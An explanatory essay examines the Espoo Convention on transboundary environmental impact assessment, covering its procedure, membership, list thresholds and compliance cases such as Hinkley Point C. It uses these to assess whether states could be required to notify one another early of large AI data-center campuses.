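# The Espoo Convention as a Precedent for Early Notice of AI Campuses

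## The Espoo Convention and why it is compared with notice of AI campuses

The Espoo Convention is a treaty about large projects, such as power stations, dams and motorways, whose environmental effects may cross a border. A government considering such a project must first warn the states likely to suffer significant harm, let them comment, and take their comments into account when it decides. Its full name is the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context. Governments adopted it at Espoo, Finland, in February 1991, within the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members include European and Central Asian states, the United States and Canada. UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, counts more than 1,000 cross-border cases under the Convention and its Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment, a sister agreement for plans and programmes.

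Nothing in the treaty concerns AI. It is compared with AI policy because it lists project types, often with a minimum size, and obliges states to tell other states about such projects before approval. Governments could write a similar duty for AI campuses, the very large data-center sites where companies train and run AI models. There appears to be no published proposal to do so on the Espoo model, so the comparison is an analogy and needs to be justified as one. The Parties' own discussions of AI are about how to use AI tools when preparing assessments. The EU has been cautious even about this. In its June 2026 statements, in the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026), it expressed reservations about a formal task force and a preference for regular sessions within existing meetings.

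### Environmental impact assessment and the gap at borders

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a national procedure for working out a project's likely effects on the environment before the authorities decide whether to allow it. Typically the developer prepares a report, the public comments on it, and the permitting authority considers both. Appendix II of the Espoo Convention, UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), sets the minimum contents of the report. The report must describe the project, its surroundings, its likely effects, the measures to reduce them, and reasonable alternatives, including not building at all. It must also state the methods and assumptions behind its predictions and the gaps in knowledge.

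National assessments can overlook people across the border. A ministry that assesses a power station answers to its own residents, so it has little reason to model the smoke that comes down in the next country, and the people living there may never learn that there was a hearing. UN Today gives the example of an industrial plant near a border, where one country gains the jobs and investment while communities on the other side worry about noise, pollution and their rivers.

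International law already had a rule about this kind of harm. Fumes from a metal smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and timber in Washington State, and an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible in decisions of 1938 and 1941. Lawyers usually treat the case as the origin of the no-harm principle, under which a state should prevent activities within its jurisdiction from causing serious environmental harm beyond its borders. But the tribunal ruled years after the damage occurred. The principle also leaves practical questions open, such as whom a ministry should write to and when.

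The Espoo Convention sets out a procedure that answers those questions. Its preamble cites some of the earlier work behind it, including a UNECE seminar on EIA in Warsaw in September 1987, principles from the UN Environment Programme, and a ministerial declaration at Bergen in May 1990. It also cites the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the East–West forum of the Cold War.

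The Convention took about six and a half years after the conference at Espoo to enter into force, because sixteen states had to ratify it first. According to the dates in Overheid.nl's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, the Dutch government's record of its membership, Albania was the first, in October 1991, and Poland was the sixteenth, on 12 June 1997. The Convention entered into force ninety days later, on 10 September 1997. That delay matters for any notice treaty on AI campuses, since a company can plan, build and refit a data center in much less time.

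### The terms and the procedure

Article 1 defines the terms that the rest of the Convention relies on. The *Party of origin* is the Party under whose jurisdiction the project would take place. The owner's nationality does not matter, so if an American company plans a site in Norway, Norway is the Party of origin. An *affected Party* is a Party likely to be affected by the project's cross-border impact. More than one state can fill either role.

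The Convention defines a *proposed activity* as any activity, or any major change to an activity, that requires a decision by a competent authority under a national procedure. The duty to notify therefore applies only where national law requires a permit or similar decision.

The Convention defines *impact* as any effect on the environment, including human health and safety, plants and animals, soil, air, water, climate, landscape and historical monuments. Effects on cultural heritage and on social and economic conditions count only if they result from changes to those environmental factors. A *transboundary impact* occurs in one Party's area and has its physical origin at least partly in another's. The definition excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature".

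Under the Espoo Convention, if a listed project is likely to cause significant harm across a border, the Party of origin notifies each Party that it thinks the project may affect, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. A state that wants to take part replies by the date in the notice. If it declines or does not reply, the remaining steps do not apply. If it joins, it receives the assessment documents, its public can comment, and the two governments consult about alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The Party of origin takes due account of the results when it decides, but may still approve the project over its neighbour's objections. It then sends the neighbour its decision and the reasons for it.

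### Which states have to give notice

The Convention's 45 Parties are the European Union, its 27 member states, and 17 others, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Canada. The United States signed on 26 February 1991 and Russia on 6 June 1991, but neither has ratified it. Iceland has not ratified it either. Signing without ratifying creates no duty to notify. China had no opportunity to sign because it is outside UNECE.

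The convention's membership makes the comparison with AI awkward, because the treaty does not bind the United States or China, which have more AI computing capacity than any other countries. General international law may require something similar of states that never joined, but without Espoo's deadlines, forms and list of covered activities.

Canada's constitution divides power over environmental assessment between the federal government and the provinces, and Canada ratified the Convention in 1998 with a reservation excluding every project outside federal jurisdiction. Eight European states objected. Several, including Sweden and Ireland, complained that they could not tell how much of the Convention Canada had accepted. France added that a state may not invoke its domestic law to excuse failing to carry out a treaty.

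Canada replied in January 2000 by citing the negotiating history. The negotiators had deleted a draft article that would have prohibited all reservations, and Canada understood this to be directly connected to a decision to leave out a special clause for federal states. Canada also insisted that its ratification and its reservation were inseparable. The same dispute could easily arise over AI campuses, because a federal government that leaves data center siting to its states or provinces could join a notice treaty with a reservation like Canada's and then owe notice of very few sites.

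### Why states outside the UNECE region cannot yet join

On 27 February 2001, the Parties agreed in principle to open the Convention to the rest of the world by adopting its first amendment. Article 17(3) now allows any UN member to accede, but the Meeting of the Parties, the Convention's governing conference, may not consider a request from a state outside the region until the paragraph is in force for every state and organisation that was a Party on the day of adoption.

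By the entry dates in Overheid.nl's table, there were 31 such Parties. The depositary's list, the United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, has 40 names, including several states that joined the Convention later and all of the original 31 except Armenia and the United Kingdom. The amendment has been in force since 26 August 2014 among the states that ratified it, so officials in 2026 who still look forward to its "entry into force" are waiting for the lock to be released.

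In June 2026 the EU called on both governments to finish ratifying before the next Meeting of the Parties. It also supported Armenia's environment minister as chair of the meeting's high-level segment. The United Nations scheduled the meeting for 1–4 December 2026 in Geneva, and it remains unclear whether either state had ratified by then. A ratification takes effect on the ninetieth day after the state deposits it, so one deposited on the last day of the meeting would take effect on 4 March 2027. The Convention's text requires the Meeting to approve each newcomer, although in June 2014 the Parties decided unanimously to lift the need for prior approval.

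A quarter of a century after the Parties adopted the change in 2001, two of them had still not ratified it. The drafters of a notice duty for AI campuses would do better to admit states from every region at the start than to begin with one region and rely on a later amendment, especially one that any original member can delay by not ratifying it.

### What an AI campus is, and why states might want to hear of one early

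An AI campus is a single site, with one or more data-center buildings, that its owner builds mainly to train or run AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running a model means using it to answer users' requests. Floor area is a poor measure of a campus's size, and two other measures are more useful.

IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 25 megawatts of overhead counts as 100 megawatts, although it draws 125 in total. The alternative is to measure computing capacity directly, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip that can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A campus with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, has a capacity of 100,000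 H100-equivalents.

When an owner replaces old chips with better ones, computing capacity may double while IT power stays the same. The replacement may not need a permit, in which case a duty based on Espoo's "proposed activity" would not cover it. A practical advantage of measuring power is that developers must settle it early, because they have to arrange a grid connection or generators long before the chips arrive.

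Some writers on international AI agreements want states to learn of new campuses while they are still plans. The most capable models need very large numbers of chips, which in turn need buildings, substations and cooling plant. These take time to build and are hard to hide, whereas anyone with access to software can copy it in minutes. If governments ever agree to limit AI training, or only to monitor one another, large sites are among the few things they can count. Some draft AI treaties would therefore have states declare them.

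A further argument supports giving notice early. Before construction, a government can still ask questions, seek assurances or propose conditions with little burden on anyone. By the time the campus is running, its owner has spent the money, and a rival that found out late may already have started a larger site in response.

There are good objections to this. Capacity is weak evidence of how a campus will be used, since the same halls can serve customers one month and train a new model the next. A developer can spread a training run over several linked sites, each too small to trigger the duty to notify. And a government may reasonably fear that a notice giving a campus's precise location and power supply would help a saboteur. I think early notice would still have some value, but these problems limit what a recipient could conclude from it.

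### Two purposes of notice

Notice of an AI campus could serve the same purpose as Espoo, which is to prevent environmental harm in neighboring states. A large campus may burn gas for electricity, keep many diesel generators for emergencies and use a lot of water for cooling. For this purpose, it is like any other industrial site, and the states with a claim to notice are those downwind or downstream.

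The second purpose is to give states early warning of strategic capacity, meaning capacity that could shift military or economic power or bring a dangerous AI system closer. Distance hardly matters for this purpose. Suppose a company plans a very large campus in Kansas. Its exhaust and water use would probably not affect any other country, so there would be no affected Party even if the United States had ratified the convention. China's government might still care more about the campus than about any factory near its own border. If the campus were instead on the Finnish bank of the Torne, the river between Finland and Sweden, Sweden might well have an environmental claim to notice, but it would have the same claim against a paper mill with the same effects on the river.

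Article 1 does not easily cover the strategic purpose. A shift in the balance of power is not an effect on air, water or health, and its economic consequences do not result from changes to them. The definition of impact does mention human safety, which a dangerous model could threaten, but applying it here is strained because the definition concerns effects on the environment. Article 1 also excludes purely global impacts, such as a danger that fell equally on the whole world.

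The 1975 Final Act, which Espoo's preamble recalls, contains a closer precedent for the strategic purpose of notice. Alongside its passages on the environment, it provided for states to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The size of the exercise was enough to trigger notice, and nobody had to show that it was likely to harm a neighbour. Under Espoo, size can help determine whether a project is listed, but the Party of origin must still judge whether a listed project is likely to cause significant harm across the border.

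## Checking whether a project is on the Convention's list

An official in the Party of origin first checks whether the project is in Appendix I, the Convention's list of activities. If it is not, there is normally no duty to notify anyone, however close the border is. If it is, the official then considers whether significant cross-border harm is likely. UNECE's public brochure *The right to have your voice heard and the Espoo Convention* notes that some countries apply the Convention to a longer list. Two governments can also agree to treat an unlisted project as listed.

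Appendix I has 22 numbered entries, running from oil refineries to wind farms. Data centers are not among them, but an AI campus may come with a power station, a field of wells or a long power line, and the list has entries for all of those.

### How the entries set a size

Many entries set a size threshold. In UNECE's current text, the list covers combustion plants with a heat output of 300 megawatts (MW) or more, schemes that take 10 million cubic metres or more of groundwater a year, and mills that make 200 tonnes or more of pulp, paper or board a day. An overhead power line is listed only if it has a voltage of at least 220 kilovolts (kV) and is more than 15 kilometres long. A 400 kV line of 14 kilometres is therefore not listed, and neither is a 110 kV line of 60 kilometres.

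A numerical threshold is hard to dispute. The developer usually has to state the project's size in its application, and an official across the border who reads the same application will reach the same answer. But a company that wants to avoid a foreign consultation can plan its mill for 195 tonnes a day, just below the threshold. Size is also a poor measure of harm. A 310 MW gas-fired plant far inland is listed and a 290 MW oil-fired plant beside a frontier is not, although the oil-fired plant may well do more damage in the neighbouring country.

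In the Convention's 300 MW threshold, "heat output" could mean all the heat that the burning fuel releases or only the useful heat that leaves the plant. Finland's assessment law applies the same 300 MW figure to fuel power, the rate at which a plant consumes energy in its fuel. On that reading, a power station that turns half of its fuel energy into electricity reaches the threshold at 150 MW of electricity.

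The Convention's list covers nuclear reactors of any size, except certain research installations of up to one kilowatt. *Underrättelse från Finland* ("Notification from Finland") concerns a plan by the energy company Kuopion Energia to heat the city of Kuopio with up to four small reactors. Their combined heat output would be at most about 150 MW, half the threshold for a gas-fired plant. Because the reactor entry has no such threshold, developers cannot avoid it by planning a smaller plant, and the Parties did not have to revise it when companies began to offer small reactors. The drawback is that officials have to consider the cross-border effects of every reactor, even when those effects turn out to be insignificant.

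Other entries indicate size only with an adjective, such as "large" dams, "large-diameter" pipelines, deforestation of "large areas", and "major" quarries, wind farms and stores of petroleum or chemicals. Such words probably helped the negotiators, since an alpine country and a flat one would not choose the same figure for a dam. They also let an official consider height, volume and setting together. However, the Party of origin makes the first judgement, and it has a reason to decide that its own dam is not large. A neighbour that disagrees cannot simply send the question to an inquiry commission, because the commission advises on the likely harm from a project already on the list.

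The Parties knew about the vague entries early on. UNECE's *Recent EIA developments and links with other ECE Conventions* (2000), prepared by a task force led by Italy, noted that the Convention set some thresholds with words such as "large" and "major", and suggested reconsidering the scope of Appendix I. Neighbouring countries can set clearer thresholds without waiting for a change to that appendix, as Appendix VI suggests that they agree on threshold levels between themselves.

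### The EU and Aarhus lists

The EU's EIA Directive governs environmental assessment inside the Union, and Annex I contains the projects that must always have one. The first version of the Directive, from 1985, inspired much of the Espoo Convention, so the two lists are similar. In several places, though, European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) has a figure where Espoo has an adjective:

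| Project | Espoo, Appendix I | EU Directive, Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Dam or reservoir | "Large" | More than 10 million cubic metres of additional water |
| Pipeline | "Large-diameter" | More than 800 mm wide and 40 km long |
| Quarry | "Major" | More than 25 hectares |
| Petroleum or chemical store | "Major" | 200,000 tonnes or more |

These figures do not define the words in the Convention, but they are an obvious starting point for an official in an EU country deciding whether a dam is "large". Unlike the Convention's list, Annex I has no entry for wind farms or deforestation. Neither list has an entry for data centers.

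The Aarhus Convention of 1998, by contrast, is meant to let the public obtain environmental information and take part in decisions. Its Annex I, the *List of activities referred to in Article 6, paragraph 1 (a)*, determines which projects give people the right to take part. It covers combustion plants from 50 MW of heat input, a sixth of the Espoo threshold, and paper mills from 20 tonnes a day, compared with 200 under Espoo. Lower thresholds make sense here because a small plant can harm residents whether or not a border is nearby, and hearing them takes less effort than consulting a foreign government.

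The difference is considerable for data centers. Diesel generators that turn 40% of their fuel energy into electricity reach the 50 MW heat threshold with 20 MW of electrical capacity, so a fairly ordinary data center could be on the Aarhus list because of its backup generators, if the authorities count them together. Unlike Espoo, Aarhus also includes in its annex any other activity for which national assessment law provides for public participation. A country that adds data centers to its national law on those terms brings them under Aarhus without any change to the treaty.

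### When a change to an existing project counts

The duty to notify also applies to a "major change" to a listed activity. The Convention does not define this phrase, which was already in the 1991 text as printed in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1991). The EU Directive uses a numerical test, under which Annex I covers an extension that meets the threshold by itself. Suppose the owner of a 400 MW combustion plant adds 250 MW. The addition is below the 300 MW threshold, so Annex I does not cover it, although the authorities may have to consider it under other parts of the Directive. Under Espoo, somebody has to decide whether the addition is major, and most people would probably say it is.

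It was harder to decide whether the list covered extending the life of a nuclear power station, because some owners wanted to change little else. According to Joint Project's *Non-Paper* (2023), from a network of environmental groups and research institutes, designers planned for these plants to run for 30 to 40 years, and many are now at or past that age. One can argue that a forty-first year continues the same activity. The opposing argument is that the original approval assumed a limited life, that materials age, and that a neighbouring country may never have had a say, since many of the plants are older than the Convention.

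The Convention's Implementation Committee, which examines whether Parties comply, found that extending the lifetime of reactors 1 and 2 at Rivne in Ukraine was a major change even without any physical works. The Meeting of the Parties endorsed the finding in 2014 after heated discussion, as The Ecologist's *Europe's ageing nuclear reactors will have to undergo environmental assessments* reported.

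Turning one finding into general guidance took another six years. The Parties set up a working group in 2017 under British and German leadership, according to the Ecologic Institute, a think tank that supported the German government in the negotiations. They adopted the guidance in December 2020, at a meeting where the Council of the European Union considered the nuclear question the most sensitive item on the agenda. The guidance is not binding, but governments use it. *The lifetime extension of French nuclear power plants* (Italy's Practice, 2022) describes a letter of 14 January 2021 to France about French reactors, in which Italy's environment ministry referred to the guidance.

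The guidance describes several situations that may amount to a lifetime extension, two of which the Joint Project discusses at length. In one, a licence with an end date runs out and the plant is to keep operating. In the other, the licence has no end date, but a safety-critical part that cannot be replaced, such as the reactor pressure vessel, has reached the end of its design life. The Joint Project, writing as an advocate, argues that any operation beyond the design life falls under the Convention. But when a licence has no end date, a government may reasonably ask which decision it is supposed to assess, because the Convention applies only to activities and changes that require a decision.

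Countries have been inconsistent in assessing lifetime extensions of nuclear plants under the Convention. Mraz (2022), in *Nuclear Power Plants Lifetime Extension*, listed such assessments at seven European plants, the earliest from 2005, and counted about 120 reactors over 30 years old. In 2020 there were active complaints under the Convention about 55 reactors at 16 sites.

Replacing the chips at an AI campus would also raise the question of whether the replacement is a major change. The Rivne finding gives some support for treating it as one, since the Committee did not require construction work. But Ukraine's authorities had to decide whether the reactors could keep running, whereas new chips may not need a permit.

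### How the Parties change the list

The 1991 list had 17 entries. On 4 June 2004 the Meeting of the Parties adopted a new one, reasoning that a longer list would make environmental assessment more important in the region. The *Second Amendment to the Espoo Convention* contains the full new list. Its additions include overhead power lines, wind farms, intensive pig and poultry farms, sewage works above a certain size, and transfers of water between river basins. The new list entered into force on 23 October 2017, more than thirteen years after its adoption.

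Adopting an amendment is the quicker part. Any Party may propose one, and the secretariat must circulate it at least ninety days before the next Meeting of the Parties. The Parties try to reach consensus but, as a last resort, may adopt the amendment by a three-fourths majority of those voting. The EU can cast the votes of its 27 member states as a bloc. If every Party takes part, there are 44 votes and an amendment needs 33. The EU can therefore block any change but needs six other states to pass one.

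Governments then have to ratify the amendment. It enters into force on the ninetieth day after three-fourths of the Parties have done so, and at first it binds only those that have ratified. Since it entered into force on 23 October 2017, the last ratification needed must have reached the United Nations on about 25 July of that year. Ratification therefore took up nearly all of the thirteen years. The Convention sets no deadline for ratifying, and a state that delays keeps its old obligations. EU members may have felt even less urgency, because the Directive already covered most of the new entries.

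The 2004 amendment also clarified that the number of ratifications needed is three-fourths of the Parties at the time an amendment is adopted, so it does not rise as more states join. This could not help much with the 2004 amendment itself, since governments still had to ratify the clarification along with the rest of it. An amendment adopted by today's 45 Parties would need 34 ratifications, so twelve Parties could delay it for everyone by not ratifying.

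Adding AI campuses to the list would require the same procedure. For comparison, Microsoft expects to take about eight years to build all phases of a four-building data center in the city of Espoo.

### Testing a one-gigawatt campus against the list

Suppose a developer plans a campus with 1 gigawatt (GW) of IT power, which is 1,000 MW, and another 250 MW for cooling and other overhead. It is a very large site but a realistic one. Equator Principles (2026), guidance for banks that finance large projects, gives a typical range of 50 MW to 1 GW both for the data centers of the biggest cloud companies and for those of newer companies that specialise in AI. The official has to compare each part of the campus with the list:

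| Part of the campus | Entry in Appendix I | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired power station, 50% efficient | 300 MW of heat | 1,250 ÷ 0.5 = 2,500 MW, so listed |
| Backup generators for the full load, 40% efficient | 300 MW of heat | 1,250 ÷ 0.4 = 3,125 MW, so listed if they count together |
| Wells for cooling, at 1.8 litres per kWh of IT energy | 10 million cubic metres of groundwater a year | 15.8 million cubic metres, so listed |
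| Grid connection | Overhead line, at least 220 kV and over 15 km | Depends on the route |
| Diesel tanks | "Major" storage | About 22,000 tonnes, so probably not listed |

An on-site power station is easy to check against the list. According to the Equator Principles, developers are building data centers faster than grid operators can connect them, so more developers are generating power on site, and gas is a favoured fuel. Assuming the same proportion of overhead, a campus that generates all its own electricity reaches the threshold at 120 MW of IT power. A 1 GW campus reaches more than eight times the threshold.

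#### Backup generators

If the campus takes its electricity from the grid, whether it is on the list may depend on its backup generators. At 40% efficiency, 120 MW of electrical capacity is enough to reach the threshold of 300 MW of heat. The Convention does not specify whether backup generators count, since they hardly ever run, or whether an official should add them together when each is far below the threshold.

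Finnish authorities do add together the fuel power of a site's generators when they apply their national law. In *Perusteltu päätelmä* (2026), a "reasoned conclusion" on a data center planned at Forssa, the Finnish licensing authority LVV based the need for an assessment on the generators' combined fuel power. The larger version of the project has 493 generators, each producing 2.5 MW of electricity and burning fuel at a rate of 6.1 MW, so fifty would be enough to pass 300 MW. The stated total of 2,611 MW corresponds to the 428 generators that the site needs at full load. Including the 65 spares would raise it to about 3,000 MW.

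The owner would test each generator for 20 minutes a month and for an hour and a half once a year, a total of five and a half hours a year. It could also run them during power cuts and some grid disturbances. Because they would run so little, the generators would pollute much less than a power station with the same fuel power. Appendix I has no criterion for hours of use, so that difference matters only later, when the official judges the likely harm.

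The Finnish approach does not bind other countries, but it is a sensible way to read the Convention's threshold, which uses the same number. A country that counted each engine separately would never list a fleet of backup generators, however big. National law can also draw attention to the generators by requiring a permit for them. When Microsoft wanted to expand a Swedish data center, Länsstyrelsen Dalarnas län (2022), the county authority, noted that the data center needed no permit but its backup power plant did.

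A developer can also install fewer generators. For Microsoft's site in the city of Espoo, Uudenmaan ELY-keskus' *Perusteltu päätelmä* (2024) compared a plan with generators at all four buildings to one with generators at only one building. Microsoft added the smaller plan partway through the assessment because it might need less backup than first thought. Vaasan hallinto-oikeus' *Vaasan hallinto-oikeuden päätös 23.6.2026 nro 826/2026* (2026), a court ruling on a permit for a Microsoft data center in the same city, concerns generators with about 161 MW of fuel power, well under 300 MW. There is no sign that Microsoft chose a smaller fleet to avoid foreign consultation, but another company could. Power cuts also disrupt AI training less than banking, because the operator can restart from the last saved copy of the model.

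#### Water

A campus drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. At 1.8 litres of water per kWh, a commonly used but fairly old American average, it would use 15.8 million cubic metres. If all of it were groundwater, the campus would pass the threshold of 10 million cubic metres at any rate above about 1.14 litres per kWh. Water from a river or lake does not count towards this entry. If the campus buys water from a town utility that pumps groundwater, the listed activity would be the utility's wells, and only if they are large enough.

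Many newer sites use much less. Microsoft reported an average of 0.30 litres per kWh across its data centers in its 2024 financial year. At that rate, this campus would use 2.6 million cubic metres. Sites in cool climates can use even less. Microsoft (2025) expects its Finnish sites to need cooling water for less than 5% of the year, and to take it from rain and municipal supplies. Its existing Swedish sites use only outside air for cooling, according to a separate leaflet by Microsoft (2025).

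Closed-loop cooling uses almost no water, even in warmer places. Pumps recirculate the same liquid past the chips, and fans or chillers remove the heat without evaporating water. The operator fills the loop once and tops it up occasionally. But chillers generally need more electricity than evaporative cooling, so saving water may increase a developer's demand for power.

#### Power lines, fuel and rock

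The entry for power lines applies only to overhead ones. Microsoft's site in Espoo connects to the grid through two 110 kV cables, which fall outside the entry because they are underground and their voltage is too low. A 1 GW campus would normally need a higher voltage, but it can still avoid the entry if it is within 15 kilometres of a suitable substation. If the line is longer, the grid operator will often build it, and the notice would then describe a power line, from which the foreign government might learn very little about the customer.

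Diesel tanks are unlikely to matter. The larger Forssa plan has room for 23,400 cubic metres of fuel, and tanks scaled to this campus would hold about 22,000 tonnes, roughly a ninth of the EU threshold for petroleum storage. Building work occasionally matters. A document published by the municipality of Vihti shows that another Microsoft data center needed an assessment under Finland's entry for extracting rock and gravel, as well as the one for power plants. In Espoo the company planned to quarry about 4 hectares, far below the EU Directive's 25-hectare threshold.

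#### How a campus can stay off the list

A 1 GW campus can therefore avoid every entry with fairly ordinary choices. The developer buys electricity from the grid, builds near a substation or lays a cable, installs less than 120 MW of backup generation, and uses closed-loop cooling. The generators then cover just under a tenth of the site's load, and batteries can keep the rest running long enough to shut down safely. Even if such a campus stood on a border river, the Convention would not require notice of it unless the two governments agreed to treat it as listed.

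The same campus with a full set of diesel generators would be on the list, at least if other countries counted the generators as Finland does. A data center of the same size that stored photographs would also be on the list, because the entry covers the generators regardless of which chips they power.

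## Judging whether another country may be affected

If a project is on the list, the official must judge whether it is likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact, meaning serious harm to the environment in another Party's territory. Many listed projects are unlikely to do so. A large paper mill on the Loire is on the list, but the river flows only through France before reaching the Atlantic, so the mill's waste water will probably not harm a neighbouring country.

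### Who makes the first judgement

The Party of origin decides whether another country may be affected, and Article 3 requires it to notify any Party "which it considers may be an affected Party". The Convention does not define a "significant" impact or set a numerical threshold for one. UNECE's edition of the treaty text suggests that neighbours agree on "critical loads" of cross-border pollution, roughly the amounts an area can absorb before harm begins, but it gives no values for them.

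This arrangement has a practical basis, since the Party of origin has the developer's application and nobody else may know that the project exists. But the Party of origin often wants the project built, and consulting another country takes time. It also knows less than its neighbour about the land across the border, such as which villages take their drinking water from the river. The Convention obliges an affected state to supply such information on request, but only after that state has received a notice and joined the assessment.

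France's handling of its older reactors shows how this judgement can go wrong. In its letter of January 2021, Italy said it was an affected Party and wanted to take part. According to UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023), France told the Committee in August 2023 that the modifications to the reactors had no cross-border impact, and did not mention Italy's letter. The Committee saw no sign that France had answered the letter. It found a "profound suspicion of non-compliance" over the first reactor at Tricastin, in southern France, and opened a formal case. By then the French nuclear regulator had authorised the modifications.

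### Projects that are not on the list

Under Article 2(5), any state concerned can ask for discussions on whether an unlisted project is likely to cause significant cross-border harm, and the other state must then take part. If they agree that it is, they treat the project as if it were listed. UNECE's public brochure gives the example of a large shopping centre in a border town, which might affect traffic or the landscape in the next country.

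Appendix III contains three criteria for these discussions:

- **Size:** whether the project is large for its type.
- **Location:** whether it is in or near a sensitive place, such as a protected wetland, a nature reserve or a historical site, or somewhere it would significantly affect the population.
- **Effects:** whether its effects are particularly complex and potentially harmful, for example because they seriously affect people or valued species, threaten the use of an area, or add more pollution than the environment can carry.

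Under Appendix III, states should consider both projects close to a border and more distant ones whose effects could appear "far removed from the site". A chemical works 200 kilometres up a shared river could qualify. The appendix is formally about unlisted projects, but Article 2(5) describes it as general guidance on significance, and the treaty contains little other guidance for officials assessing listed projects.

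The weakness of Article 2(5) is that it requires Parties to talk but not to agree. A Party of origin that attends the meeting and says no has complied. But refusing to talk is a breach, as the Committee told Ukraine in 2023. Hungary had asked about the possible reopening of a gold mine at Muzhiyevo, near its border, and the Committee had no evidence that Ukraine had entered into discussions.

States also use Article 2(5) when they disagree about what the list covers. In April 2023 Belarus complained about the barrier Poland had built through the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage site on their border. Poland replied that the Convention did not cover the barrier and that national security took precedence anyway. Belarus insisted that Article 2(5) applied. The Committee asked both governments how they defined "deforestation" and "large area", the terms in the list that might apply, and asked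 Belarus whether it had requested consultations.

Suppose the one-gigawatt campus that stays off the list were on the Finnish bank of the Torne. Sweden could require Finland to discuss it, and the size criterion would support Sweden's case because a gigawatt is large for a data center. But Sweden would still have to persuade Finland that the campus was likely to harm Swedish territory, and the design choices that kept it off the list would also have removed many of the usual sources of harm.

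### How the Implementation Committee reads "likely"

The Implementation Committee applies a much lower standard for "likely" than ordinary English, in which a likely event is one that will probably happen. In its 2023 report, the Committee repeated an earlier opinion that "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded", reasoning that the precautionary principle underlies the Convention. Under that principle, a government should not wait for proof of serious harm before it acts. The opinion comes from 2008 findings on Romania's complaint about the Bystroe canal, which Ukraine was building in the Danube delta.

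In 2023 the Committee applied the standard to a plan for a large tourist complex in Ukraine's Svydovets mountains. The nearest border was 78 kilometres away, and the Committee conceded that cross-border effects were not self-evident. It still thought an assessment might identify significant harm, because the complex was large and the river Tisza linked it to the borders of the states concerned. The Committee closed the case because there was no evidence that the project was going ahead, but said that if it did, Ukraine should assess whether the Convention applied.

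This standard does not appear in the treaty. Craik and Koivurova (2011), in *Subsidiary Decision-making under the Espoo Convention*, describe the Committee's opinions as formally non-binding but authoritative. The Committee gives reasons, follows its own earlier opinions, and publishes them in the hope that governments will follow them too. In 2011 the Meeting of the Parties urged governments to take those opinions into account. A government can still reject an opinion, but it risks an adverse finding later.

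Article 3 gives the Committee some support because it requires the Party of origin to notify states that "may" be affected. A practical argument for notifying is that a notice takes little work compared with a full assessment, and often only the neighbour can say whether the harm would be serious. But the Parties wrote "likely" when they could have written "possible", and an official can rarely rule out every way a large plant might cause harm abroad, so the standard, read literally, would require governments to send notices that nobody needs.

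As a precaution, Lithuania sends other Parties information about some projects that are highly unlikely to affect them, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*. The ministry's record of cases distinguishes these from formal notifications. This lets the neighbour examine the project itself without Lithuania having to concede that significant harm is likely.

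#### Hinkley Point C

The best-known dispute about the word "likely" concerns Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor nuclear power station on the west coast of England, about 150 miles from the Irish coast. Its developer, the French company EDF, concluded that significant cross-border effects were not likely. The British government agreed, did not notify other states, and gave planning consent in 2013.

Objections came from several countries. An Irish environmental group and a member of the German parliament took the matter to the Implementation Committee. Austria, which is much further away than Ireland, examined the project through its environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. The agency's expert statement, *Hinkley Point C* (2013), estimated the possible effects abroad using a model of how the risk from severe reactor accidents spreads across Europe.

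The disagreement over Hinkley was about very rare accidents, since nobody expected the station to harm Ireland or Austria in normal operation. Suppose each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe accident in any year. With two reactors running for 60 years, the chance of a severe accident over the life of the station is about 1 in 8,000. If "likely" refers to the chance that harm will occur, the British conclusion is right. But the Austrian statement warned that such calculations leave out some hazards and are only very rough indicators of risk.

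The Committee instead asked whether a severe accident would cause significant harm abroad if it happened. Energy Voice reported that the Committee wrote to the British government of a "profound suspicion of non-compliance" for failing to notify countries that fallout from an accident might reach, however unlikely the accident was. In 2016 it found the United Kingdom in breach because nobody could exclude significant cross-border harm from a major accident. Flynn (2016), in *2016 Parliamentary Question to the Department for Energy and Climate Change*, asked the government what this meant for its policy on Hinkley. The minister, Andrea Leadsom, said that Britain took its international obligations very seriously and referred to the Committee's "proposed recommendations".

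The Meeting of the Parties still had to endorse the Committee's recommendations. According to The Independent, the Committee also recommended that Britain suspend work at the site until it was clear whether a notification would still be useful. But the Parties' meeting in Minsk in June 2017 ended without a decision on any of the compliance cases. EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017), an opinion article, complained that this left other countries with no legal precedent to follow. The following month, the UK Government (2017) wrote to Germany that the Parties had not endorsed the recommendations and maintained that it had not breached the Convention. It nevertheless invited Germany to comment on the project's environmental information. The Parties resumed work on the compliance cases at an extra session in Geneva in February 2019, where they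 adopted eight decisions on individual cases.

The compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, the treaty on public participation, also reached a similar view of rare accidents. On 19 June 2017 (Oireachtas, 2017), it adopted findings on complaints against the United Kingdom and Germany about Hinkley. The committee held that authorities must consider how severe an accident's effects would be even if the risk is very small, according to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*. The British government replied that it was confident Hinkley would have no significant effect on any other country's environment.

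Britain was later more willing to notify other countries. For Sizewell C, a similar station on the east coast, the Planning Inspectorate's *Regulation 32 Transboundary Screening* (2021) named only the Netherlands for notification at the first screening, and no state at the second or third. But according to Umweltbundesamt, the government also notified Austria and carried out a cross-border assessment. The Netherlands has gone further, consulting ten potentially affected Parties about keeping its Borssele reactor open after 2033.

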